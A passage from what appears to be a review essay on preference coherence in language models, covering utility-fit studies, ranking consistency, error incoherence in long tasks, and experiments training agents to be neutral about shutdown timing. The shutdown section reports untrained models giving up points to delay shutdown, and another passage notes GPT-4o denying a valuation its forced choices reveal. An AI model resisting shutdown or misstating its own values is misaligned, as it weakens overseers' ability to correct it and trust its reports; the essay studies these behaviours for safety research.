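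The predictions became more accurate as models became larger. Cycles became rarer, and for the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed one. The utility of a lottery also moved closer to the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers let models answer in their own words, for example by naming one painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results favour the standard view and fit Grace's prediction about capability.

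The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it mainly by how decisively a model chose. But an even split between two outcomes can mean that the model is indifferent, that it has a preferential gap, or that it always answers "A". The fitted utilities can't distinguish these cases, because the fit assigns every outcome a mean utility, and any two means are either equal or ranked.

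### Order, wording and mixed rankings

In later tests, language models again rarely made circular choices on simple questions, but their answers depended on how the experimenter asked. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investment portfolios. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1, and most had almost perfect completeness scores. Yet some models with high completeness scores favoured one of two identical portfolios, so something other than the contents must have determined their choice. The models also broke the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change how the first two compare.

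A test can also fail to distinguish a preferential gap from a habit of picking whichever option comes first. The test in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presents each pair of options twice, in opposite orders, and requires the same choice both times. A model that always picks the first option fails, and so does one that answers "incomparable" both times, although only the second shows any sign of a preferential gap.

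Models are less consistent on moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 12 sets of moral dilemmas that varied in severity and in the order of the options. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices. Only 8 passed a stricter test that also required the choices to be decisive. GPT-5.2 did best: 10 of its 12 sets fitted a single ranking and 6 passed the stricter test. No model had a consistent ranking in all 12.

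A model may be inconsistent in this way because it has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. This could produce the same cycle as the majority votes of the three people buying a car. If a model followed each buyer's ranking a third of the time, it would make each choice in that cycle in two thirds of cases.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven models whose weights anyone can download. The models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a driving accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.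 Inconsistencies remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to the choices and tested it on pairs they had held back. The mixture usually predicted those choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains for accidents and half-lives. For the accidents, a single ranking that protected children and pregnant women was enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while describing human answers to the same dilemmas took several. The most common human ranking resembled Gemma's, but another protected doctors and executives at the expense of children.

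Extra rankings can reflect confusion about facts rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed several rankings for city populations, partly because it placed Denver third in some and forty-first in another. Chawla and colleagues also point out that correlated errors could look like several rankings, and that nobody has confirmed the rankings by examining the models' internals.

They go too far in concluding that no single ranking with noise can explain the choices. Their test assumes that if a model usually picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, it picks *x* over *z* at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This can fail when some outcomes have more variable utilities than others, as Mazeika and colleagues allow. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The formula then gives *x* an 84% chance of beating *y* but only a 69%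 chance of beating *z*, even though the means form a single ranking. Differences in variance can't explain a full cycle like the one with the athlete, however, because the option with the higher mean should always win more than half the time.

The results give some support to treating a model as a group of subagents. In Wentworth's committee, every member can veto a trade, but here each answer follows only one ranking, so nothing prevents the model from accepting a series of trades that leaves it worse off by every ranking. The evidence that models mix several rankings is also disputed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested whether choices could come from several consistent rankings and found that this description failed in at least half of the sets for every model.

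### Errors in long tasks

A model could give consistent one-letter answers and still act erratically when a task takes hundreds of steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They split the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is zero for a model that makes the same mistake every time and close to one for a model whose mistakes follow no pattern.

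On science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the same pattern appeared between long and short attempts at the same question. Model size had mixed effects. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

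A larger model can be more incoherent in this sense without being more erratic overall. Suppose a larger model reduces bias² from 0.04 to 0.01 and variance from 0.01 to 0.005. Its answers scatter less, but variance's share of the error rises from 20% to 33%. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the models grew, they learned what to minimise faster than they learned to minimise it reliably.

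Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, though systematic errors could still dominate if developers train models on the wrong objective. Their main experiments tested 2025 models on tasks with known targets, so they measured reliability rather than preferences. The results are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering* because an agent with stable preferences can still act unreliably, just as a chess player who always wants to win may blunder differently in every game. But they count against assuming that greater capability alone will make an agent's actions serve a single goal.

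### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley and his co-authors have tried to build the agents he proposed, which have a preferential gap between any two courses of action that end in shutdown at different times. These gaps are meant to keep the agents from resisting shutdown.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) tested its method only on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. On one of its grids, shutdown comes after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds a third. The agent can collect a coin worth 2 if it has two steps, or a coin worth 4 if it has three. An agent rewarded for coins learns to press the button every time.

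The new method instead rewards the agent for the share it collects of the coins available in a run of its chosen length. It also reduces the reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length over a series of 32 runs. The agent does best by choosing each length about half the time and always taking the best coin it can reach before the run ends.

The researchers score agents for neutrality, which is highest when an agent chooses all lengths equally often, and for usefulness, the average share of available coins it collects. Even on new grids, the trained networks scored about 0.75 out of 1 for neutrality and were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suspect that random choice kept the agents from relying too heavily on details of the training grids.

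The latest results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* come from two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen chose a long run over a short one with 99.5% probability, and Llama with 79%. After training on 2,048 prompts, both models chose each length about half the time on new tasks, and almost always took the best option for the length they chose.

A harder test checked whether the models would give up points to delay shutdown, a choice they had not met in training. Suppose an agent has an even chance of a short run worth 10 points or a long run worth 30, for an average of 20. It can accept a trade that lowers these values to 9 and 28 but raises the chance of the long run to 90%, for an average of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 28 = 26.1 points. An agent that maximises its expected score accepts the trade, while one with the intended gaps refuses because the trade lowers the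 value of both runs.

On prompts like this, training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models before training, but almost never afterwards. However, Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown even when a delay would have improved runs of both lengths, so it had partly learned to avoid delaying shutdown in general.

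Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usefulness score does not reflect a large loss. On the grid with two coins, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while an agent that presses it half the time averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, but both agents would still get full marks. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and plan to test whether neutral agents can be useful in that sense.

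These experiments show that training can give small models behaviour much like a preferential gap without making them worse at choosing among runs of the same length. The agents keep choosing both lengths even when one offers many more coins, so they are not indifferent between equal numbers of coins. However, a utility function that counts only the share of available coins would fit much of this behaviour. The experiments also don't show that gaps would arise in ordinary training, or survive in a much more capable agent that could gain by closing them.

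### What could produce the answers

Even a perfect utility fit would not show how a model arrives at its answers. Developers train chat models to respond as a particular kind of assistant, so one model might choose by working out what a kind and careful assistant would say. Another might store a value for every outcome and compare the values. Both may choose a cure for malaria over a pet parrot and be consistent across all 500 outcomes. The same utilities would then fit both models, although the first model's answers come from a shared structure, the character it has learned to play.

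*Utility Engineering* reports that simple programs can be trained to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity, and that the predictions improve with model size. So the larger models contain information about the ranking. But that would also be true if a model worked out what its character would prefer before it answered. To find out what drives the choices, researchers would need to change the suspected cause, for example by altering the stored information or the character, and see which choices change.

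The same model can also give different answers depending on how a question is put. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. They note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's if asked directly. A single ranking that describes the forced choices doesn't predict this denial, which may come from a general principle the model has learned to state.

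Forced choices also hide some of the best evidence of preferential gaps. Chawla and colleagues report that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or say that they are picking at random. Such a reply may reflect a preferential gap, or only a learned habit of avoiding controversy. If the model can answer only "A" or "B", these replies are lost, and the result looks like a weak preference or a tie.
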